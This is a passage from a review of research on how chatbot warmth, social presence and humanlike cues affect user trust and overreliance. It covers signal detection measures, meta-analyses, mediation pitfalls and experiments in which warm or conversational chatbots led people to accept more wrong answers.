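Their results also show that the amount of overreliance measured depends heavily on how it is defined. The AI gave wrong advice 1,115 times, and in 625 of those cases (56%) the dermatologist's final answer was also wrong. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, all 625 count as overreliance. But in 543 of them the dermatologist was wrong before seeing the advice. The dermatologist switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 82 cases, which is 14% of the wrong-advice cases in which the initial answer was right.

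The 14% is the better estimate of how much harm the bad advice did, although it may be a little low. Some of the 543 might have reconsidered if the AI had disagreed with them. The study also counted answers near the middle of the slider as wrong, so some of those answers came from people who were undecided.

A researcher can also record whether people check the advice, for example by opening a source, searching the web or asking someone else. It helps to count checks separately for right and wrong answers. If people check 30% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, they are sometimes careful but can't tell when they need to be. A low rate of checking is hard to interpret on its own, because people don't need to look up what they already know.

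### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

People may accept more wrong answers because they have become worse at telling them from right ones, or because they have become more willing to accept answers in general, right or wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate these two causes with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people make yes-or-no judgements from uncertain evidence.

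The method assumes that answers vary in how believable they seem to the user, and that the user accepts those that seem believable enough. Right answers seem more believable on average than wrong ones, but some wrong answers seem more believable than some right ones. Discrimination, written d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, written *c*, is how believable an answer has to seem before the user accepts it.

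d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

*c* = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 40% becomes −0.25. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. A negative *c* means they lean towards accepting answers, and a positive *c* means they lean towards rejecting them.

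In a hypothetical experiment, a plain chatbot and a sociable one give the same 100 right answers and the same 100 wrong ones. Participants decide correctly when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

| | Plain chatbot | Sociable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | 40 | 52 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
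| Acceptance threshold (*c*) | −0.14 | −0.45 |
| Correct decisions out of 200, if the AI is right half the time | 130 | 128 |
| Correct decisions out of 200, if the AI is right 90% of the time | 138 | about 154 |

Users of the sociable chatbot accept 12 more wrong answers, so overreliance has risen. They can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but their threshold for accepting an answer is lower.

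Whether the lower threshold does any harm depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right half the time, correct decisions fall slightly, from 70 + 60 = 130 with the plain chatbot to 80 + 48 = 128 with the sociable one. If it is right 90% of the time, it gives 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and correct decisions rise from 126 + 12 = 138 to 144 + 9.6, or about 154. Users of the sociable chatbot make more correct decisions whenever the AI is right more than about 55% of the time.

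To get enough wrong answers to study, a researcher may well make the AI wrong half the time. A lower threshold for accepting answers then looks worse than it would with a more accurate chatbot. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, users of the plain chatbot accept 67% of its answers and users of the sociable one accept 77%, so both groups accept too few.

But counting correct decisions treats every mistake as equally bad. In the 90% case, users of the sociable chatbot accept 18 more right answers and about 2.4 more wrong ones. They are worse off if accepting a wrong answer does more than 7.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. So large a difference is unlikely for film recommendations. But the woman on warfarin could end up in hospital if she accepts a wrong answer, whereas rejecting a right one means a call to a pharmacist.

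In real experiments, people's threshold for accepting advice is often too high. Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to accept advice of either kind.

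On one of the tasks, detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time. People could have done much better by accepting more of the AI's advice, so a sociable AI that lowered their threshold for accepting it would have helped them. The 34% and 80% may not carry over to chatbots. For four of the datasets, including the hotel reviews, Berger and colleagues had to estimate how often people took the advice by comparing people who saw it with people who didn't. In the other six, people had already answered without the AI, so they had an answer of their own to defend. Someone who asks a chatbot a question without any idea of the answer will probably accept its reply more easily.

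### Three possible effects of presence

A feeling of presence could lower people's discrimination. A user who is enjoying the conversation might read less critically and find it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the invented experiment, she might accept 64 right answers and 46 wrong ones instead of 70 and 40. Her d′ would fall from 0.78 to 0.46, while *c* would hardly change. She would make 118 correct decisions if the AI were right half the time and 126 if it were right 90% of the time, both fewer than with the plain chatbot. But she would still accept 110 answers in the experiment, so a researcher who only counted how often she agreed with the AI would see no difference.

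Alternatively, presence could lower the acceptance threshold. Doubting an answer may feel a little rude when somebody seems to be there, so the user accepts answers they would otherwise question. As in the table, users would then accept more right *and* more wrong answers, and d′ would stay about the same.

Presence could instead make people more comfortable without changing their decisions. They would rate the sociable chatbot as more present and more pleasant, and perhaps say they trusted it more, but would accept the same 70 right answers and 40 wrong ones. To show this, a researcher would need both ratings and decisions from the same people. These effects could also combine, for example if users became both less critical and more willing to accept its answers.

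Telling the effects apart takes a lot of data. With only the invented experiment's 200 decisions per chatbot, all independent of each other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′ would run from about −0.5 to +0.5. That range includes both no change and the loss of more than half of people's discrimination. Finding no significant difference in discrimination or in decisions in a small experiment is therefore very weak evidence that no difference exists.

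*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides a real example, though it tested explanations rather than social cues. Adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But how often people overrode wrong advice did not differ significantly (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against interpreting the improvement as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

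### How closely trust and reliance go together

Trust ratings are much easier to collect than hundreds of decisions about right and wrong answers, but they can be a poor substitute because reported trust is often only weakly connected to how much people rely on the AI. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review by Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), did conclude that people use more advice from advisers they trust, whether human or AI.

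Among the dermatologists, ratings on a five-item trust scale explained 5.8% of the variance in weight of advice, which corresponds to a correlation of about .24. Küper and colleagues also report that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in the share of wrong answers corrected and 21% in the share of right answers kept. Those percentages are probably wrong, because the test statistics printed beside them imply about 6% and 4%. They seem to have reported the correlations (about .24 and .21) without squaring them. If so, trust was weakly related to all three measures.

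Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to correct a wrong answer after good advice, but less likely to keep a right answer against bad advice. If they had been better at telling good advice from bad, they would have been more likely to do both. The simplest explanation is that they had a lower threshold for accepting advice. The study didn't vary trust, so it can't show that trust caused the difference.

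*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger relationship, a correlation of .425, between people's self-rated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. One would expect a higher figure here, because a question about relying on a system is closer to the behaviour than a question about trusting it. Even so, people's ratings explained only 18% of the variance in how often they followed the recommendations.

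*The relationship of trust and dependence*, a review of earlier research on automation, found that the correlation between trust and dependence across people was on average quite low. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, greater reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased dependence. If social cues work in a similar way, a sociable chatbot could raise trust ratings noticeably but change behaviour much less.

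People can also rely heavily on something they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students doubted the AI's accuracy but used it often. They trusted teaching assistants more but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. One student said AI was "terrible at math" but was the only option when stuck at 2 a.m.

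Eight interviews can't show how common this is, and the evidence is only the students' own accounts of what they did. Pal and colleagues also use "reliance" to mean more than accepting an answer. A student who turns to an AI every night and works through each step of its reasoning isn't over-relying on it. But the interviews do show why a trust rating might miss heavy use, since the students used the AI mainly because it was available and private. They liked that nobody was judging them, so a chatbot that felt more like a person might put some of them off.

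### Everyday chat

Most of these measures assume that people get one piece of advice and then accept or reject it, but conversations with chatbots rarely work that way. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, points out that users rephrase their questions, ask for other versions, combine parts of several replies and look things up elsewhere. The woman in the kitchen might ask, "Are you sure? I'm on warfarin", and get a different answer. Scoring her reaction to the first reply would then record overreliance that never affected what she did.

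Pyae surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. Three-quarters said they often asked a chatbot to rephrase or improve an answer, and two-thirds said they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them was .01. If that is right, many people trust chatbots in general but check them out of habit, and their trust ratings are a poor measure of how exposed they are to mistakes.

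The survey can't establish quite that much. It measured trust and checking with one question each, and people may well exaggerate how often they check. Most participants were students, and about three-quarters worked or studied in computing or engineering. When Pyae left out five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation became −.12 (confidence interval −.28 to +.04). More trusting people might therefore check somewhat less often.

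The usual procedure is also artificial because it makes people give their own answer before they see any advice. The woman in the kitchen asked because she had no answer of her own. Answering first may make people think harder and defend their view, so these experiments could understate how readily people accept answers at home.

Researchers can deal with much of this by scoring the end of a conversation instead of a single reply. They can plant an error in a chatbot's first answer, let people ask and search as much as they like, and record whether people still believe the error or act on it at the end. They can calculate discrimination and threshold from those final decisions in the usual way. By logging follow-up questions and searches, they would also learn whether a more sociable chatbot made people check less, which could be dangerous even if their trust ratings stayed the same.

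Over-trust is harder to detect in advice on personal and moral questions, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes may have no single correct answer. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, a researcher can measure how much the reply changed her opinion, but has no correct answer for judging whether it changed too much.

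## Do people who report more presence also report more trust?

People who say a conversational AI feels more present also tend to say they trust it more. *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drew on 65 articles about chatbots and voice assistants and found an average correlation of 0.44 between ratings of social presence and trust. If someone's presence rating is one standard deviation above average, we would expect their trust rating to be 0.44 standard deviations above average. Presence ratings account for only about a fifth of the variation in trust ratings.

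The results behind this average vary widely, and about 93% of the variation comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The correlation was 0.45 in samples from countries such as China, Japan and India, but only 0.17 in samples from countries such as the US and UK. The studies also differ in what they call trust. Ng and Zhang (2025), in *Trust in AI chatbots*, reviewed 40 articles and found that researchers define and measure trust inconsistently.

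Trust correlated about as strongly with presence as with the product's performance (0.43), its perceived usefulness (0.42) and social influence (0.45), which is roughly whether other people encourage someone to use it. One possible reason is that all these ratings partly reflect a customer's general opinion of the product, so someone who is pleased with it may rate it highly on everything. This can't be the whole explanation, since ratings of humanlike qualities had a correlation of only 0.28 with trust.

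### Adding social cues

To find out whether making a chatbot more sociable changes people's trust, researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) combined such experiments on text chatbots from 142 papers with 41,642 participants. More humanlike versions got more favourable responses by 0.36 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.44), so the average user of a humanlike version responded more favourably than about 64% of the people who used a plainer one.

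But the 0.36 is an average across attitudes, perceptions, feelings, rapport, trust and behaviour, so it doesn't estimate the effect on trust or behaviour alone. A chatbot could produce a difference of that size by seeming friendlier, even if nobody believed it more.

The largest of these meta-analyses, *Automated social presence in artificial agents* (Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues, 2026), is about presence itself and combines 165 studies with 54,917 participants. Presence was strongly associated with customers' satisfaction, engagement and loyalty, and more weakly with psychological well-being. The associations were weaker in emotionally charged encounters and in long-term ones. But customers can be satisfied and loyal because a chatbot is pleasant to deal with, and still check what it tells them.

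Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, provide the most useful comparison because they calculated effects on presence and trust separately. They searched for experiments published up to May 2020 on social robots, a term they used broadly to include virtual characters and voice assistants. The table gives their results as correlations, where 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Where there are two numbers, the lower includes unreported non-significant results as zero and the higher excludes them.

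| Social cue | Effect on presence | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 0.24–0.30 | 0.20–0.31 |
| Voice | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Language | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Appearance | 0.07–0.08 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Face and gaze | 0.69 (one study of 24 people) | 0.17–0.28 |
| **All cues** | **0.17–0.18** | **0.14–0.17** |

If presence produced trust, the cues that raised presence most should also have raised trust most. Movement fits this pattern, but language raised trust more than voice did while raising presence less. However, one of the language experiments compared a robot that made errors with one that didn't, and errors are a good reason to trust a robot less.

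Four of the voice experiments measured both outcomes. In the largest, with 640 people, a human voice raised presence by 0.15 and trust by 0.07 compared with a synthetic voice. In another, with 110 people, it raised presence by 0.06 and trust by 0.28. The other two found almost no effect on either. Four experiments are far too few to settle the question, but in these, a larger effect on presence doesn't seem to go with a larger effect on trust.

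Correlations among existing users also look stronger than the effects of changing a design. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covered four experiments that varied humanlike features and one study of people who already used a virtual assistant. Several of the experiments found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions. In the study of existing users, people who saw their assistant as more humanlike trusted its integrity more. We would expect this pattern if people who already trust an assistant come to see it as more humanlike, but five studies are too few to establish that.

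### Less presence, similar trust

Comparisons between artificial agents and human partners seem to count against the idea that presence produces trust. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, people felt less presence with agents than with humans, by 0.28 of a standard deviation. Trust was also lower with agents, but the differences were much smaller and not statistically significant, at 0.11 of a standard deviation for trust ratings and 0.02 for trusting behaviour, such as taking a risk on a partner.

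These numbers are weaker evidence against presence increasing trust than they appear to be. If the whole 0.44 correlation between presence and trust existed because presence causes trust, a presence gap of 0.28 would produce a trust gap of 0.28 × 0.44, or about 0.12. Trust ratings were 0.11 lower for agents, with a confidence interval from 0.23 lower to 0.01 higher. That gap is almost exactly what we would expect in that case, but it is also compatible with presence having no effect.

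The behavioural result is stronger evidence against an effect of presence, but it is not decisive. Its interval runs from 0.16 lower to 0.12 higher, so a gap of 0.12 is barely possible. Zhou and colleagues also used a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured no difference over some difference by about 13 to 1 for trusting behaviour, but by less than 3 to 1 for trust ratings. Participants also rated agents as less competent than people, by 0.46 of a standard deviation, so even a clear gap in trust might have had little to do with presence.

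### A chatbot that pays compliments

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) tested whether flattery makes a chatbot feel more present and whether this is connected with trust. In the study, 224 people in the US discussed self-driving cars for about six minutes with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. One version was warm and gave compliments such as "That's an excellent point!" The other avoided praise and emotion and wrote in a professional style. Sun and Wang also varied whether the chatbot came to agree with the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides.

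Participants then rated the chatbot's presence on five statements worded like Gefen and Straub's, about qualities such as human contact and sociability. The complimentary version averaged 4.10 out of 7 and the neutral version 3.56, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Participants hardly noticed the compliments, rating the complimentary version 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral version 4.81. Sun and Wang report this second difference as significant, but the standard errors they give suggest that it wasn't.

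Participants reported their trust in the chatbot in three ways. For cognitive trust, they rated it on scales between pairs of adjectives such as unreliable and reliable. For affective trust, they rated, among other things, whether it would respond caringly if they shared their concerns. The third measure was whether they intended to keep using it and would recommend it.

Sun and Wang then used mediation analysis to test whether the compliments could have raised trust by raising presence. The method has two steps. It estimates how much the compliments raised presence, which was 0.54 points. It then estimates how much higher people's trust ratings are for each extra point of presence, comparing people who used the same version. For cognitive trust the results imply about 0.30 points. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

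0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16 points of cognitive trust

The confidence interval for this effect ran from 0.03 to 0.32. The indirect effects on affective trust (0.27) and intentions (0.17) were also significant. All three effects are small on a seven-point scale. The effect on affective trust may be the largest partly because the affective trust scale's statements about caring resemble the presence scale's statements about warmth.

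Sun and Wang don't report the total effect, which is whether people who got the complimentary chatbot trusted it more than people who got the neutral one trusted theirs. We can't infer this from the indirect effect, because compliments might also reduce trust by seeming insincere. There are signs that they did for some people. Participants rated the complimentary chatbot less authentic when it came to agree with them than when it kept presenting both sides (3.55 against 4.03). Twenty-six participants wrote sceptical comments about this complimentary, agreeing version, and one compared it to a "yes man". By contrast, agreeing made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic (4.09 against 3.71).

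The compliments also made no visible difference to people's opinions of self-driving cars, which did not shift significantly overall. In an exploratory count, averaged across the two kinds of stance, about 64% of people with the complimentary chatbot and 65% with the neutral one kept or strengthened their original view.

### A humanlike presenter labelled as AI

In a larger experiment, *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (Huo, Li and Lin, 2026) showed 536 people in China a video about the health risks of poor sleep and how to use melatonin safely, a subject where bad advice could do harm. Half saw a cartoonish 3D woman who mostly stood with her arms at her sides. The other half saw a much more realistic woman who gestured, greeted them, introduced herself as an AI and addressed them directly.

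Both videos carried an "AI-generated" label throughout, gave the same health information and warned that it could not replace a doctor. Both also paused for viewers to choose between two responses. The humanlike version was about 28 seconds longer because of its greeting and more conversational wording. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

The humanlike presenter seemed about 0.95 standard deviations more present. Huo and colleagues then tested a longer chain, in which presence makes the presenter seem more credible and credibility makes viewers trust the information. The presenter's indirect effect on trust through this chain was 0.20 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.27. Its direct effect on trust was −0.04 and not significant.

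This direct effect is easy to misread as showing that the humanlike presenter failed to raise trust. It is only what remains after the model has accounted for presence and credibility. The published results imply two other routes as well:

| Route from the humanlike presenter to trust | Approximate effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Through presence, then credibility | 0.20 |
| Through presence alone (0.95 × 0.17) | 0.16 |
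| Through credibility alone (0.27 × 0.51) | 0.14 |
| Direct | −0.04 |
| **Total** | **0.46** |

The total is a rough reconstruction because Huo and colleagues estimated some of these paths in separate analyses. But it suggests that viewers of the humanlike presenter trusted the information nearly half a standard deviation more, even though the information was the same and they could see that she was an AI. This is better evidence than the indirect effect because it relies only on random assignment, not on a theory about what happened in between.

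### Why mediation doesn't show cause

Both experiments randomly assigned each person to a version, so if presence ratings differ between the versions by more than chance would produce, something about the versions must be responsible. But the second step of the analysis depends on comparing people who felt more presence with people who felt less within the same version, and that difference wasn't randomly assigned.

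People who report more presence could differ in many other ways from people who report less. Someone who enjoys talking about cars might feel more engaged with a chatbot that discusses them and also think better of its answers. Trust might also come before presence. A viewer who decides early on that the presenter knows about sleep may pay closer attention to her and so feel more strongly that she is there. Participants rated presence and trust in the same questionnaire, so the data would look much the same whichever came first. Huo and colleagues say their analysis can't establish the order.

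Researchers usually arrange these variables according to theory, and their arrangements differ. Huo and colleagues put presence after humanlike cues. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of trust in chatbots, treats presence as affecting how humanlike a chatbot seems. *Relational intelligence in AI chatbots*, a survey of 690 Chinese tourists, treats presence as changing how strongly trust leads to engagement. A model can fit the data well in any of these arrangements.

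A made-up example shows how far wrong mediation can go. Suppose that compliments raise presence by 0.5 points but have no effect on trust, and that presence has no effect on trust either. Some participants are in a good mood and rate everything higher. As a result, among people using the same chatbot, each extra point of presence goes with 0.3 extra points of trust. The analysis would give:

indirect effect = 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.15

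direct effect = total effect − indirect effect = 0 − 0.15 = −0.15

With enough participants, both effects would be statistically significant. A researcher might conclude that compliments raise trust through presence and lower it in some other way, when they do neither. The false indirect effect of 0.15 is about as large as the one Sun and Wang found for cognitive trust. Theirs may be real, but the total effect is needed to judge it.

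Sun and Wang, and Huo and colleagues, each resampled their data 5,000 times to calculate confidence intervals, which show how much the estimates might vary from sample to sample. Resampling can't correct for good moods or any other shared cause, because that cause affects every resample too.

### Generous raters

Like mood, rating habits make presence and trust ratings rise and fall together when the same people give both. Some people tend to use the top of a rating scale, others avoid it, and some agree with most statements whatever they are about.

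Suppose that a person's general generosity as a rater has a correlation of 0.5 with their presence score and 0.5 with their trust score. Statisticians would say that each scale has a loading of 0.5 on this response style. The style then adds the product of the two loadings to the correlation between the scales:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The two scores would therefore have a correlation of 0.25 even if felt presence and trust were unrelated. If response style had affected the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined this much, it would account for 0.25 of the 0.44 and leave 0.19 for everything else.

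Nobody knows what the loadings were in those studies, and they probably varied. Loadings of 0.5 would produce a higher correlation than the 0.17 that Zhang and colleagues found in Western samples, so response style probably had a weaker effect there. But loadings of 0.4 would add 0.16, which is nearly all of the correlation they found.

Huo and colleagues checked for this problem by measuring how much of the variation in all the answers a single underlying factor could explain. It explained 37%, which they acknowledge does not rule the problem out. The check is weak because response style can explain only a quarter of the variation in each scale, as in the example above, and still produce a correlation of 0.25.

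Response style distorts comparisons between versions much less. Random assignment spreads generous raters about evenly, so they raise the averages for both chatbots and leave the difference roughly unchanged. The rise in presence from 3.56 to 4.10 is therefore more believable than the indirect effect that Sun and Wang calculated from it.

Asking about presence and trust in different formats should also help, because a tendency to agree with statements can't affect a choice between "unreliable" and "reliable". Sun and Wang used adjective pairs to measure cognitive trust but statements to measure presence and affective trust. The indirect effect was smaller for cognitive trust. This could be because the shared format inflated the effect for affective trust, or because presence affects people's feelings about a chatbot more than their judgement of its reliability.

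### Better designs

Researchers can remove the effect of shared response style by having different people rate presence and trust. For example, they could build 20 versions of a chatbot and randomly assign each person to one. Half of each group would rate presence, and the other half would rate trust. If the versions rated most present were also the most trusted, individual rating habits couldn't explain the match. A fluent version might still seem both more present and more competent, so the researchers would need to keep answer quality the same across versions.

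Researchers could also raise presence in different ways. One version of the AI might reply faster, another might use the person's name, and a third might refer back to something the person said earlier. If presence itself increases trust, versions that raise presence by the same amount should raise trust by about the same amount. If the third version raises trust much more than the others for the same increase in presence, people may be responding to a sign that it has understood them.

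Researchers could also interrupt the feeling of presence. Everyone would talk to the same sociable chatbot, but halfway through, some would see a plain screen describing how the program produces its replies, which should lower their presence ratings. If their trust doesn't change, presence probably wasn't supporting it. If their trust falls too, the explanation itself may have made them doubt the chatbot, so the researchers would also need a group who read the same explanation before starting.

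Measuring presence during the conversation and trust after it would at least measure them in the right order. But people who liked the chatbot from the start could still rate both highly for that reason. Asking about presence partway through might also make people think about it when they otherwise wouldn't.

Detecting a total effect on trust takes many more participants than most of these studies had. The compliments in Sun and Wang's experiment raised presence by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. Even if the 0.44 correlation between presence and trust were entirely causal, that increase would raise trust by only 0.3 × 0.44, or about 0.13 of a standard deviation. An experiment with 112 people per version would have about a one-in-six chance of detecting a difference that small, and would need nearly 900 per version for an 80% chance. This may be one reason researchers rely on mediation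 analysis, which can find a significant indirect effect in samples too small to show a difference in trust.

### Trust ratings without wrong answers

The self-reports show that designers can make a chatbot or presenter feel more present, and that people who feel more presence usually report more trust. Huo and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a more humanlike presenter can raise trust in the same information, but we don't yet know whether the feeling of presence caused the increase.

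These ratings don't measure calibration, because nobody compared them with how often the AI was right. Sun and Wang chose a topic on which reasonable people disagree, so accepting the chatbot's view was neither correct nor incorrect. In Huo and colleagues' experiment, both presenters gave the same advice, and viewers didn't have to tell good advice from bad.

The ratings also don't measure behaviour. If trust in chatbots correlated with reliance on them as weakly as it did among the dermatologists Küper and colleagues studied (about 0.24), and presence affected reliance only through trust, presence and reliance would correlate at about 0.44 × 0.24, or 0.11. Presence ratings would then explain about 1% of the variation in how much people relied on the chatbot. The dermatologists' AI didn't converse, and presence might affect behaviour without changing trust ratings, so experiments need to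 observe what people do when a sociable chatbot is wrong.

Even asking people what they intend to do can fail to reveal over-trust. Huo and colleagues found that viewers who trusted the health information more were more willing to adopt it. But they counted searching for more evidence and consulting a professional as adoption, along with applying or sharing the advice. A viewer who plans to take melatonin tonight because the presenter recommended it could get the same score as one who plans to ask a doctor first.

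## Do warmer, more conversational chatbots get more wrong answers accepted?

In four of five recent experiments, people were more willing to accept wrong answers from a text chatbot when its style was warmer, more conversational or more personal. In the fifth, an assistant argued against a panel of experts and persuaded people most when its style was plain. But a warm style can also make people accept more right answers, so accepting more wrong ones doesn't necessarily mean that people have become worse at spotting errors.

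All five experiments varied the chatbot's style. That is not the same as varying how present it felt, and most of the researchers didn't measure presence.

### More wrong answers, but also more right ones

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard trivia questions, each with four options and a chatbot's answer already on the page. Each participant saw three right chatbot answers and three wrong ones. One question asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. Before choosing, participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI.

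The researchers randomly gave each person either a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which exclaimed "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended by offering to explore the topic further. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones, so the facts stayed the same. On a seven-point scale of perceived warmth, the warm chatbot averaged 5.66 and the neutral one 4.78, but the study had no scale for presence.

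Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm. The warm style roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, meaning the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing (a coefficient of 0.72, p = .030). It nearly doubled the odds for right answers too (0.66, p = .057). For a participant with average scores on the other measures who got a wrong answer first, their models imply that agreement rose from about 35% to 53% for wrong answers and from about 75% to 85% for right ones.

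Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers because only that one passed the usual .05 cut-off for significance. But the effects for right and wrong answers are almost the same size. The coefficients differ by 0.06, with a standard error of roughly 0.5 for the difference, so there is no evidence that warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong. We would expect similar increases for both if warmth made people more willing to accept any answer but left their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones about the same. The data are too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss of that ability as well.

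On questions the chatbot got wrong, people using the warm version were not significantly less accurate (coefficient −0.29, p = .347), even though they agreed with its wrong answers more often. This can happen because each question had three wrong options, and someone who switches from another wrong option to the chatbot's is no less accurate than before. The estimate is also imprecise. It is compatible with anything from warmth cutting the odds of a correct answer by more than half to raising them by a third.

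The statistical models adjust for how much people said they trusted chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, but people gave both ratings after seeing its answers. If the warm style made people more trusting, comparing people with equal trust would hide part of its effect. The coefficients could therefore be larger or smaller than the full effect of warmth.

One of the six questions is also doubtful. It asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and the researchers counted 2009 as right and 2000 as wrong. They acknowledge that 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, is right on a looser reading, so agreeing with the chatbot on this question is weak evidence of gullibility.

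The warm style had no detectable effect on whether people asked the chatbot more questions, opened another AI or visited ordinary websites. Most people had a fixed habit, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People were about as likely to check when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. So if warmth made people accept more answers, it probably did so when they decided what to believe, after any checking. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of them held it against the chatbot.

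A larger experiment gives much stronger evidence that a change in style can make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, asked 462 working adults which country in each of six pairs, such as Spain and Poland, had more people. After each answer, an AI recommended the other country, and the participant could switch.

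In the neutral version, the AI recorded the participant's choice, restated that the question was about population and made its recommendation. In the other version, it said it could see why the participant might have chosen that country, called the choice understandable and claimed to have taken the participant's perspective into account. Neither version supported the recommendation with facts.

When participants had been right and the AI wrong, they switched answers in 24.2% of decisions in the neutral group and 32.3% in the group that got the understanding message (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.89). When participants had been wrong and the AI right, they switched in 26.3% and 39.4% of decisions, respectively (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.38 to 2.35). The message seems to have increased helpful switching slightly more than harmful switching, but the difference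 between the two effects was not significant.

The understanding message appears to have had almost no effect on people's overall accuracy. Participants were right at first in 1,777 of 2,772 decisions (64%), so the AI's advice was right only 36% of the time. If both groups started out equally accurate, the message added about five harmful switches and about five helpful ones per 100 decisions, and accuracy would have fallen from 64% to about 58% in both groups. Accuracy fell because people sometimes followed an adviser that was less accurate than they were. At the same rates of switching, the message would have improved overall accuracy if the AI had been right in more than about 38% of its disagreements with participants.

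The experiment can't show whether the message changed people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The AI always recommended the country that the participant hadn't chosen, so it was right whenever they were wrong. Someone who knows that Spain has more people than Poland will probably ignore the advice, while someone who guessed Poland may switch. The first person would seem to have recognised bad advice and the second good advice, when each had only acted on how much they already knew. To test this, researchers would have to decide before the participant answers whether the AI will be right, which means it would sometimes agree with them. Mizrak and colleagues say that their design leaves this question open.

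It is also unclear which part of the message mattered. It was longer as well as friendlier, and it told people that their choice was understandable. That reassurance might make changing their minds less embarrassing, an effect that would have little to do with warmth in general.

### False claims about health

People also ask chatbots about medicine, where a wrong answer can do more harm than one about the population of Spain. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran a preregistered online experiment with 477 people who believed they were testing a new health assistant. Each participant sent one question from a list of samples, and the assistant replied with false information, for example that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

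People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the conversational style weakening the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. That assumption might be a good reason not to confide in a chatbot, but it is irrelevant to whether a claim such as "ginger cures cancer" is true.

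The experiment has two limits. Every participant received false information, so we can't tell whether the conversational style would have made true information more credible too. The outcome was also only a rating by volunteers testing an app. Somebody with cancer would have far more reason than they did to doubt the claim about ginger.

Liao and Sundar also tested whether giving people a way to verify the answer would make them more sceptical. Some participants had no way to verify it, and some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which some had to click before continuing and others could skip. The icon alone did not lower credibility, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who could verify the answer did so.

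People who choose to click a verification button may already doubt the answer, so their lower ratings don't show that clicking caused the doubt. The compulsory button is a fairer test because everyone has to click it, whether or not they doubt the answer. It is also more annoying, and people might start clicking it without reading if they saw it after every answer.

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, interviewed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, who had an average of 15 years' experience. Each worker looked at four pictures of WhatsApp conversations in which a chatbot answered a health question, and said whether she would follow its advice. About half of the advice was wrong. In one case, a mother wanted to give birth in a health facility but her family resisted. The right advice was to keep counselling the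 family, and the wrong advice was to stop.

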